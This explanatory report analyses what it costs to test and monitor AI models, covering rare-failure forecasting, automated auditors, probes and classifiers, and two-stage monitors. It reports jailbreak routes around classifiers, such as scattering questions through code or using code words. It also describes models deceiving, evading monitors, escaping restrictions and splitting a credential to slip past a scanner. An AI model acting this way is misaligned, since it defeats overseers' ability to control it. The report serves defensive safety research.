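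The method's savings depend on how the red-teamer measures the elicitation probabilities. A developer can calculate the probability of one exact wording in a single pass through the model. But a harmful answer can take many forms, so for a more realistic experiment the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query. At 100 answers each, 1,000 queries would cost $40 at Luna's price. A red-teamer could instead spend that $40 on one answer to each of 100,000 different queries and check whether any were harmful. Forecasting becomes much cheaper only at larger scales. For 100 million queries, direct sampling would cost $40,000 and the forecast would still cost $40. But that forecast would extend five orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and Jones and colleagues never checked forecasts beyond three.

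They also used their forecasts to decide which model should write the test queries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more effective queries than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they assumed that it cost 10 to 100 times as much. Forecasts based on a small sample from each model identified the better use of a fixed budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the choice made a difference of more than a factor of 100. In one case, the best option was to buy ten times as many queries from Haiku, even though the risk rose faster with each additional query from Sonnet. Cheap models can therefore be good red-teamers, but a red-teamer should run a small trial before relying on one.

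### Searching where failures are likely

In importance sampling, the red-teamer oversamples inputs that are likely to cause a failure, then weights each failure to correct for the oversampling. If input x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the test, a failure on x has weight p(x)/q(x).

Suppose a failure occurs once in a million ordinary inputs, and a red-teamer finds a way to choose inputs that cause it once in 100 tries. Suppose also that each failing input is 10,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so each failure counts as a ten-thousandth of one. A thousand tries would produce about ten failures, which together count as a thousandth of a failure. Dividing that by the 1,000 tries gives the correct rate of one in a million. The red-teamer has measured it with 1,000 samples instead of several million.

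Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tested this on models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. They estimated how often a random input would make the model produce one particular token. They first measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model. At $0.0004 a run, 4.3 billion runs would cost $1.7 million and an estimate would cost $26.

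The researchers compared two versions of importance sampling with two methods that don't search for failures. Those two methods record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fit a statistical distribution to it, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the token. All four methods were better than ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling was generally the best. But importance sampling has to find some inputs that cause the failure. If it finds none, its estimate is zero, the same as it would be for a perfectly safe model.

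Parulekar and Liu (2026) worked on this weakness in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Their method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one case in ten reaches a first threshold, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on through nine thresholds. The final event then has a probability of one in a billion, but each step is easy to measure. At every threshold, the method discards the cases that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. It does this with the model's internal activity, which is easier to change slightly than its text.

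When Parulekar and Liu weighted overestimates and underestimates equally, the new method beat the best earlier method based on internal activity on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older method could win because it tended to overestimate. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might therefore reasonably prefer the older method and accept some false alarms.

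These techniques are still far from practical for testing agents. They estimate the chance of a single token in response to random text drawn from a known distribution, while an agent's harmful action may depend on a hundred earlier steps. They also require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have. If someone could extend them to large models, they would reduce the cost of testing more than several years of falling prices would.

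### Replaying real use

Developers, unlike outside red-teamers, can draw realistic test inputs from their own records of how people use their models. They can take past conversations, remove the old model's last reply, and have a new model write its own. A judge then looks for harmful replies. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from previous usage in this way, or running a small trial with real users before a full release.

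This deals with two of the problems above. The inputs come from real use in roughly the right proportions, and the new model has much less evidence that it is being tested, because the conversation was real up to that point. Littlewood and Strigini cite industrial experience in which tests that matched real use correctly predicted software's later reliability.

Replaying a chat costs about as much as any other sampling, but replaying an agent's run is expensive because the model has to read a long history. If a past run is 100,000 tokens long, having Fable 5.2 read it and choose the next action costs about $0.80 in input tokens. Three million such replays would cost $2.4 million, or half that if the developer can wait for the results. Luna could read the same histories for $60,000. Each replay also tests only one action. To see what the new model would do after that, the developer has to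 provide the action's result, and the files and websites from the original run may have changed or disappeared. Another model can invent the result, but that brings back some of the artificiality that replaying was meant to avoid.

Past use is also an imperfect guide to future use. People give a more capable model different work, and attackers adjust to its defences, so the conversations that matter most for a new model may be ones nobody would have started with the old one. Jones and colleagues point out that a developer can keep forecasting after release, using current requests to estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. Those forecasts would reflect new kinds of use, but users would already be exposed to the model.

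### Automated auditors

Red-teamers can also have a model invent the situations, using the auditor, target and judge arrangement described earlier. The best-known tool for this is Petri, the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, which Anthropic released for free in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation, the auditor acts it out with the target, and a judge scores the transcript for signs of misbehaviour. According to Anthropic, a researcher can test a new idea with minutes of hands-on work.

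Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models, using 111 instructions. Petri's auditor got models to deceive, try to undermine oversight, and cooperate with people who wanted to do harm. Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in its research. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulated situations more realistic, so that models would be less likely to notice the test.

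The table gives an illustrative cost for one audit of Fable 5.2. It assumes 30 exchanges of 1,000 new tokens each, and that the auditor and the target each write half of the tokens. The Fable figures include caching, and the judge is Haiku 5.5.

| | Haiku 5.5 as auditor | Fable 5.2 as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $0.99 | $0.99 |
| Auditor | $0.05 | $0.99 |
| Judge | less than $0.01 | less than $0.01 |
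| Total | $1.04 | $1.98 |

A cheap auditor roughly halves the cost of an audit, but the target then accounts for about 95% of what remains, so further price cuts for small models would save almost nothing. The cheap auditor might also write less convincing scenarios, so a more expensive one could be well worth the extra 94 cents per audit. Auditing each of the 111 original instructions once would cost a modest $116 with the cheap auditor or $220 with the expensive one, although a target that reasons at length before each reply could cost several times more.

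Running each of the 111 instructions 1,000 times with the cheap auditor would cost about $116,000, but the 111,000 runs would not be independent trials. If the target always behaved the same way in a given scenario, finding no failures would show only that it fails in fewer than about 2.7% of scenarios of this kind. Better coverage requires new scenarios, which people have to either write themselves or, if a model proposes them, check for real differences.

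Even with unlimited scenarios, an auditor can't measure how often a model fails in real use, because the auditor is trying to make it fail. Jones and colleagues note that deliberate searches can find behaviour too rare to matter and miss common failures by looking in the wrong place. Auditors are much better suited to finding faults that developers can fix. A search that finds a one-in-a-million failure after 1,000 attempts saves the cost of millions of random samples.

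There is some evidence that automated searches can now match large groups of people at finding weaknesses in AI safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of finding weaknesses in the company's safeguards at least as well as all of the hundreds of people who had taken part in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report them. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties it ran between April and September 2026 and declared the goal met in October. The comparison covered one type of safeguard, filters that block help with biological weapons, and Anthropic assessed the results itself.

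Comparing two searches also gives an estimate of how many weaknesses both missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose people find 20 weaknesses, an automated system finds 30, and 15 appear on both lists. The system has found three quarters of the weaknesses that people found. If it has also found three quarters of all weaknesses, there are 40 in total. The two searches together have found 35, which leaves five undiscovered. But the estimate assumes that the searches are independent, and some weaknesses are probably hard for both people and models to find. More than five would then remain, and repeating the same automated search would not reveal how many more.

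## What does it cost to monitor every interaction?

Testing before release misses some weaknesses, so developers also monitor their models in use. Monitoring ordinary chats has become very cheap. Anthropic reports that its first system for blocking help with weapons added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and that the system's successor adds about 1%. Agents cost more to monitor, and the 20% overhead OpenAI has disclosed is mainly for them.

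### Three kinds of monitor

The most expensive kind of monitor is a second language model that reads the exchange and judges it. A developer can describe what to look for in plain English, change those instructions the same day, and have the model explain its verdict. But the monitor has to process the whole exchange again, and any explanation uses more output tokens.

A classifier is a model trained to make one kind of judgement, and it produces a score instead of a written verdict. Anthropic makes its classifiers by further training small language models on examples of harmful and harmless conversations. These classifiers are cheaper to run than a large model, but detecting a new kind of harm may require new training data.

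A probe is the cheapest monitor. It uses the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, so it doesn't have to process the text itself.

The cost of monitoring every interaction varies widely with the type of monitor. A model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 54 billion operations. Using a second model of the same size as the monitor would double that. A classifier with 4 billion parameters would add 8 billion operations, or 15%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, which adds 0.0007%. Input tokens are cheaper than output tokens, so a monitor that mostly reads probably costs less than these operation counts suggest.

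### Why a probe costs almost nothing

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers. The model needs these numbers to write its answer and normally discards them afterwards. In the example that Cunningham and colleagues use, there are 46 layers with 4,096 numbers in each, or 188,416 numbers per token. The probe multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results, which takes two operations per number and gives the total of 377,000. It then converts the sum into a probability of harm:

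p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe learns w and b during training, so using it takes only this one calculation per token. The probe also stores one extra number, a running average of its scores, so that a single odd token doesn't stop a harmless answer.

Training the probe is harder than running it. Each training conversation has a single label, but the probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. If two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can score the opening as harmless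 without a penalty.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to get around a model's safeguards, known as jailbreak attempts. The attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time, almost as rarely as against a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Both monitors were set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifier did, which would be a nuisance for researchers.

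Activations are free only to someone already running the model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) explicitly assumes this for its probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. A company that uses a closed model through a provider's interface normally can't see the activations, so it must pay for a separate monitor. Each new model also has different activations and needs a newly trained probe, which adds to the fixed cost of testing and preparing that version.

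### How Anthropic reduced the overhead

Anthropic used two classifiers, one to check what the user sent and the other to check the model's answer. Together they added 23.7% to the cost of inference, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic built them mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trained them on example conversations generated from a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic says they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

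Red-teamers then found two ways around them. They could scatter a forbidden question through a harmless-looking computer program and have the model piece it together. They could also have the model answer in a private code, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that reads only the answer can't interpret such a code. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more than the pair. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front of it, and later replaced that smaller one with a probe.

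The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
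| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large, but there is weaker evidence that the final system is the hardest to break. If it were no better than the original pair, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system also refuses slightly more real queries than the two before it. Anthropic's claim that refusals fell by 87% compares a refusal rate of 0.050% with the 0.38% from 2025. Compared with the pair in the table, the rate fell by about a third.

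The 1% overhead depends on which model the classifiers protect. The exchange classifier costs the same to run whichever model it checks, so it adds a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. Anthropic calculated the 1% figure for Claude Opus 4.0, but ran its month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.0 cost five times as much per token as the Sonnet models, so if computing costs follow prices, the same monitor would add about 5% to the cost of a Sonnet model.

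### The arithmetic of a two-stage check

The savings come from running the expensive check on only a small share of traffic. Let c₁ be the cost of the first check and c₂ the cost of the second, both as a percentage of the cost of serving the main model. If the first check passes on a share q of the traffic, then:

overhead = c₁ + q × c₂

Suppose the first check costs 0.1%, the second costs 50%, and the first sends 2% of the traffic to the second. The overhead is 0.1% + 2% × 50% = 1.1%, compared with 50% for running the second check on all traffic.

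The formula also explains why the probe saved Cunningham and colleagues so much. Their small classifier cost about a third as much as the exchange classifier and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the exchange classifier costs 1 unit, the two together cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of that. The probe cost almost nothing and passed on 5.5%, so the total fell to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

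The first stage mostly determines how much detection is lost in exchange for these savings. If it flags 90% of harmful exchanges and the second stage correctly blocks 95% of those, the system catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. The other 10% never reach the second stage, so improving that stage could raise the total to 90% at most. An attacker who finds a prompt that the probe doesn't flag therefore avoids the second-stage classifier too.

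A developer can catch more harmful exchanges by making the first stage more sensitive, which raises q. If flagging 10% of traffic instead of 2% raised the first stage's detection rate to 98%, the system would catch 93% of harmful exchanges and the overhead would rise from 1.1% to 5.1%. Almost all of the extra flagged traffic would be harmless. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a first stage that flags 2% of traffic passes on 2,000 of every 100,000 exchanges to catch at most one harmful exchange. A better-trained probe would therefore save money mainly by raising fewer false alarms.

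False alarms at the first stage do little damage because the second stage can correct them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, which quickly rejected most of the picture and concentrated its computation on the rest. The paper also cites work from 2025 in which a probe backed by a language model did most of what the language model could do alone, for little more than the cost of the probe.

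Google's probes for Gemini pass about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model. *Exstill* (2026), which reviews safeguards of this kind, reports that the combination does better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. That saving is hard to reconcile with the 8% figure. If the escalated exchanges were of average length, running Flash on them would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all traffic. For both figures to be right, those exchanges would have to be much shorter than average, or the figures would have to come from different settings. The hardest part of the work was getting probes that worked on short inputs to work on long ones, which suggests that probes may work less well on agents' long transcripts.

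In the worked example, the agent's input costs about $4 per attempt on Claude Fable 5.2, and half of attempts succeed. An overhead of 1.1% would add about 9 cents per completed task, close to the 8 cents the example already allows for one reading by a cheap model. If a newer agent costs three times as much to run and the overhead stays at 1.1%, monitoring also costs three times as much. The percentage should fall if the developer can keep using the same small classifier, because the classifier's price drops while the agent's rises.

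### What OpenAI pays to monitor agents

OpenAI's 20% figure is a share of the monitored inference compute, and it varies a lot between workloads, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The monitoring system is similar in design to Anthropic's. Probes check every token the model generates and pass anything suspicious to a series of language models that use more compute at each stage. These models examine the agent's tool calls, its reasoning where available, and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages as probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

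Because the probes cost almost nothing, nearly all of the 20% overhead must come from the later stages. To produce that overhead, the probes would have to escalate a fifth of all activity if investigating a run costs as much as the run, but only 2% if it costs ten times as much. The August announcement doesn't show which is closer to the truth, so outsiders can't tell whether better probes or cheaper investigators would save more.

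The announcement also describes how OpenAI has expanded its monitoring. It had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its frontier models and its largest training runs. By August 2026, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable GPT-6 Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

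The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the 20% reflects internal research and OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers. Two weeks later, OpenAI released Astra and extended similar monitoring to all customer use involving tools, "with significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026). If the customer monitoring also comes to 20%, monitoring an agent that costs $4 per attempt would cost $1.60 per completed task instead of $0.08. The total safety cost in the worked example would rise from $0.30 to $1.82.

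*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives some evidence of what OpenAI gets for the money it spends on monitoring. It describes an earlier monitor for an internal model that could work for very long periods. OpenAI had suspended use of the model after it got around its restrictions several times. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems generous for one of the misses, a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out.

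As models improve, a monitor that reads the same number of tokens may also catch a smaller share of sabotage, which would raise the cost of catching any given share. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and that it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks when researchers instructed it to evade the company's monitors. These findings come largely from tests that used such instructions, and OpenAI's alignment evaluations suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

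### Checking each action in Claude Code

Anthropic has published more detailed error rates for auto mode, a feature of its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code normally asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow the action instead of the user.

The classifier checks only some actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read or search files go ahead without it, as do edits inside the user's project, which the user can inspect and undo later. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. It is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and works in two stages. It first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews the same material again, this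 time reasoning before it decides. The second stage can reuse almost all of the first stage's input from the cache, so its main cost is the reasoning.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage catches 93.4% of overreaching actions and the second upholds about 89% of those blocks, so together they catch 83%. The second stage also cuts the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, which is probably worth the extra missed actions for ordinary coding. At 8.5%, an agent that takes 100 checked actions would almost certainly be stopped at least once for no reason. At 0.4%, the chance is about a third, and the agent usually needs only one retry after a false alarm. If the classifier blocks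 three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in.

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

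An outside test with 128 constructed scenarios, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, produced much worse figures. Auto mode failed to block 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. It missed so many partly because 93 of the 253 actions were of kinds that skip the classifier, but even among the actions it did check, it missed 70%. Anthropic's cases came from real sessions, so both results could be correct, but the 17% may not apply to other kinds of work.

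Auto mode appears to stop dangerous commands more often than the people it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

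Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the computer it was protecting, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

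In a test by the company Trajectory Labs, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models without auto mode. At that rate, fewer than one success would be expected in 720 attempts, so the test can't show whether auto mode made any difference.

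Anthropic doesn't say what auto mode costs, beyond "a small number of extra tokens" for each tool call. In August 2026, it stopped charging subscribers for those tokens, so a subscriber can no longer work out the cost from their own usage.

### Before the action or after it

A check before an action can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for the result. Anthropic keeps the wait short by skipping low-risk actions and settling most of the others with a one-word answer. A review afterwards doesn't slow the agent down and can use half-price processing, but it may come too late. The agent described earlier took 98 actions in 22 minutes, including sending a message to the wrong person, and would have finished before a 30-minute alert arrived. But OpenAI's long-running model spent about an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment before it published its results on a public website.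 A monitor that detected the search in its first few minutes could have raised the alarm in time.

Checking before each action can cost less than reading the finished transcript once, if the monitor reads only part of the history. In the worked example, reading the finished transcript once costs 4 cents, while rereading the full history at each of 100 rounds costs 24 cents. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the results of tool calls because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Adding this material back made the classifier worse at spotting overreaching actions. If what remains is a tenth of the transcript, 100 checks cost about 2.4 cents. These costs are for a run of fixed length, and repeated checks become more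 expensive relative to a single reading as runs get longer.

Checking single actions is harder when each step looks harmless. In one case OpenAI describes, a security scanner blocked its long-running model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the whole credential never appeared in what the scanner checked. OpenAI then built a monitor that follows the run and can pause it so the user can review what happened and decide whether to continue. This kind of monitor can stop a plan already under way, but it may not stop the first harmful action.

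A sensible approach is to check irreversible actions beforehand and review everything else afterwards. Claude Code already works roughly this way, since it lets the agent edit project files freely but checks commands that might delete data or send it elsewhere. The list of safe actions has to be right, however. Anthropic found that it had to suspend users' blanket permission for the agent to run Python programs in auto mode, because a Python program can do almost anything.

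### Every interaction or a random sample

A developer who can't afford to run an expensive monitor on every interaction could run it on a random sample. The table uses the earlier figures, with a monitor that costs half as much as serving the model and catches 95% of the harm in the interactions it reads.

| Method | Overhead | Harmful interactions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive check on everything | 50% | 95% |
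| Expensive check on a random 2% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Probe on everything, expensive check on the 2% it flags | 1.1% | 85.5% |

The probe catches 45 times as much harm as random sampling for almost the same money. Even a probe that flagged only a tenth of harmful interactions would catch about five times as much as random sampling.

Random sampling can still reveal what the probe misses, because a developer who investigates only flagged interactions will never learn about the others. Suppose the developer in the worked example runs the expensive check on 100,000 randomly chosen attempts that the probe passed. At $2 each, these checks would cost $200,000, or two cents per completed task. If the check was reliable and found no harm, the rule of three would put the rate of missed harm below 3 in 100,000. That still allows up to 600 harmful attempts among the example's 20 million. OpenAI's evaluations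 of its monitors include audits of current internal traffic, simulated attacks, and tests on recorded incidents.

A random sample can also reveal behaviour that an agent repeats. If an agent does the same harmful thing in 100 separate runs, the 2% sample has about an 85% chance of catching it at least once. If the agent wipes a company's database once, the chance of catching it is 1.9%, and the review would probably happen after the data was gone.

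## Do longer agent runs raise oversight costs faster than prices fall?

People give agents longer tasks each year, so monitors have more tokens to read, but the price of reading each token is falling. Monitoring a completed task gets cheaper only if the price per token falls faster than the number of tokens grows. Published estimates of both rates vary so widely that they could support either answer, depending on which estimates apply to a monitor.

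### How many tokens a longer task needs

AISI has measured how the tokens an agent needs rise with the length of the task. It took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag hacking tasks, and found the successful run of each that used the fewest tokens. It then compared that number with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship is a power law:

tokens needed = k × Tᵅ

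Here T is the human time, k is a constant, and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that is twice as long needs 62% more tokens if α is 0.7 and twice as many if α is 1.

The trend is an average with wide variation around it, and AISI has tested it only in hacking and software engineering. It agrees loosely with Bai and colleagues' finding that human time and token use are only modestly correlated in software repair. The way AISI chose its runs could also bias α in either direction. Many models have solved the short tasks, which gives each of those tasks more chances of a success that uses unusually few tokens and makes the trend look steeper. But the data leave out successes that would have needed more tokens than the budget allowed, mostly on long tasks, which makes the trend look flatter.

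AISI's illustration doesn't fit its estimate very well. In it, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task and millions on a one-hour task. Taken literally, token use grows about a thousandfold when task time grows sixtyfold, which would make α about 1.7. These are rough orders of magnitude and the fitted range is better evidence, but an α that high would reverse some of the results below.

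### Comparing the growth rates

If a monitor reads as many tokens as the agent uses, the cost of monitoring a task changes each year by this factor:

yearly change in cost = hᵅ ÷ d

Here h is the factor by which tasks get longer in a year, and d is the factor by which the monitor's price per token falls. The formula assumes that people give each new model tasks at the limit of its time horizon. The success rate and the number of attempts per completed task then stay the same.

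AISI estimated that time horizons on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, time horizons grow 5.9-fold a year and tokens per task grow 3.5- to 5.9-fold. If the price of monitoring falls thirteenfold, as in Roodman's estimate, monitoring a task costs 55% to 73% less a year later, and the 8 cents spent per completed task in the worked example would become 2 to 4 cents. If the price falls by only 40%, as in Zhu's, monitoring costs 2.1 to 3.5 times as much, and the 8 cents would become 17 to 28 cents.

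Some other estimates of h are lower and some are higher. METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January, gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. More recently, METR estimated growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. AISI's 4.7 months comes from tests limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, AISI found a 60% steeper trend, which would shorten the doubling time to around three months.

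The table shows the cost of monitoring a task after one year, where 1 means no change.

| Time horizon doubles every | Growth in tokens per task | Cost if price falls 13-fold | Cost if price falls 5-fold | Cost if price falls 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.3 to 3.3 | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.46 to 0.66 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| 4.7 months | 3.5 to 5.9 | 0.27 to 0.45 | 0.69 to 1.2 | 2.1 to 3.5 |
| 3.6 months | 5.0 to 10 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
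| 3 months | 7.0 to 16 | 0.54 to 1.2 | 1.4 to 3.2 | 4.2 to 9.6 |

The cost rises in every row if prices fall 40%, but a thirteenfold fall lowers it in every case except a three-month doubling with α close to 1. If α were 1.7, tokens per task would grow about twentyfold a year even at AISI's 4.7-month doubling, and a thirteenfold price fall would not offset that growth.

### How fast are tasks really getting longer?

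The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error of that size in the 3.6-month doubling time would put yearly growth between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

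The time a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 models on 228 tasks to fit a flexible curve relating the two. Difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A horizon growth rate estimated partly from models in the 2-to-30-minute range may be too high for today's models, which are well beyond that range.

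Measurements are weakest for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model appeared to have cheated. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the time horizon as 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Under AISI's power law, a task at the longer horizon would need at least 9 to 24 times as many tokens as one at the shorter horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

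Monitoring costs depend on the tasks people assign, which may be much shorter than the longest a model could complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied. These differences are plausible because real work is messier than a benchmark, and they suggest that the lower rows of the table are too pessimistic for most customers. Developers can avoid guessing by recording how many tokens their customers' tasks use each month.

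### Which price fall applies to a monitor?

Part of Roodman's thirteenfold fall comes from newer models needing fewer tokens to reach the same answer. A monitor can likewise use fewer tokens for its own reasoning and verdict, but not for the transcript it reads, because the agent determines the transcript's length.

In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Token use fell more than eightfold but the cost fell only about threefold, so each output token had become nearly three times as expensive. A developer who moved a monitor from the first model to the second would have paid more for each token, although the second model might well have been a better monitor.

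Zhu's 40% fall is in the price per token, which is closer to what monitoring costs. Even with the 57% fall he found for the cheapest models, a 4.7-month doubling would still make monitoring 1.5 to 2.5 times as expensive after a year. But OpenAI's 80% price cut on GPT-5.6 Luna reduced that one model's token price to a fifth, enough to offset most or all of a year's growth at that rate. Cuts of that size would be needed every year to keep monitoring affordable.

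Newer agents may also need fewer tokens for a task of a given length. The power law doesn't capture this because it compares different tasks instead of following the same task over time. Token use has often fallen on work that models can already do. If a new agent needed half as many tokens for every task, all the costs in the table would halve.

### Tokens processed and tokens written

The formula above also assumes that a monitor reads as many tokens as the agent uses. But an agent processes far more tokens than its transcript contains, because it rereads its history on every call. In the earlier 100-round run, which left a transcript of 200,000 tokens, the agent read:

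2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million

A run of 200 rounds produces 400,000 tokens of transcript, but the agent processes 40.2 million. Doubling the length of the transcript roughly quadruples the tokens processed.

AISI measured total tokens consumed, which presumably includes the tokens agents reread from their own history. If agents keep their full history, a 3.5- to 5.9-fold increase in tokens processed means the transcript is only 1.9 to 2.4 times as long. After a 40% price fall, a monitor that reads the transcript once would then cost 1.1 to 1.5 times as much, rather than the 2.1 to 3.5 times it would cost if the transcript grew as much as total tokens.

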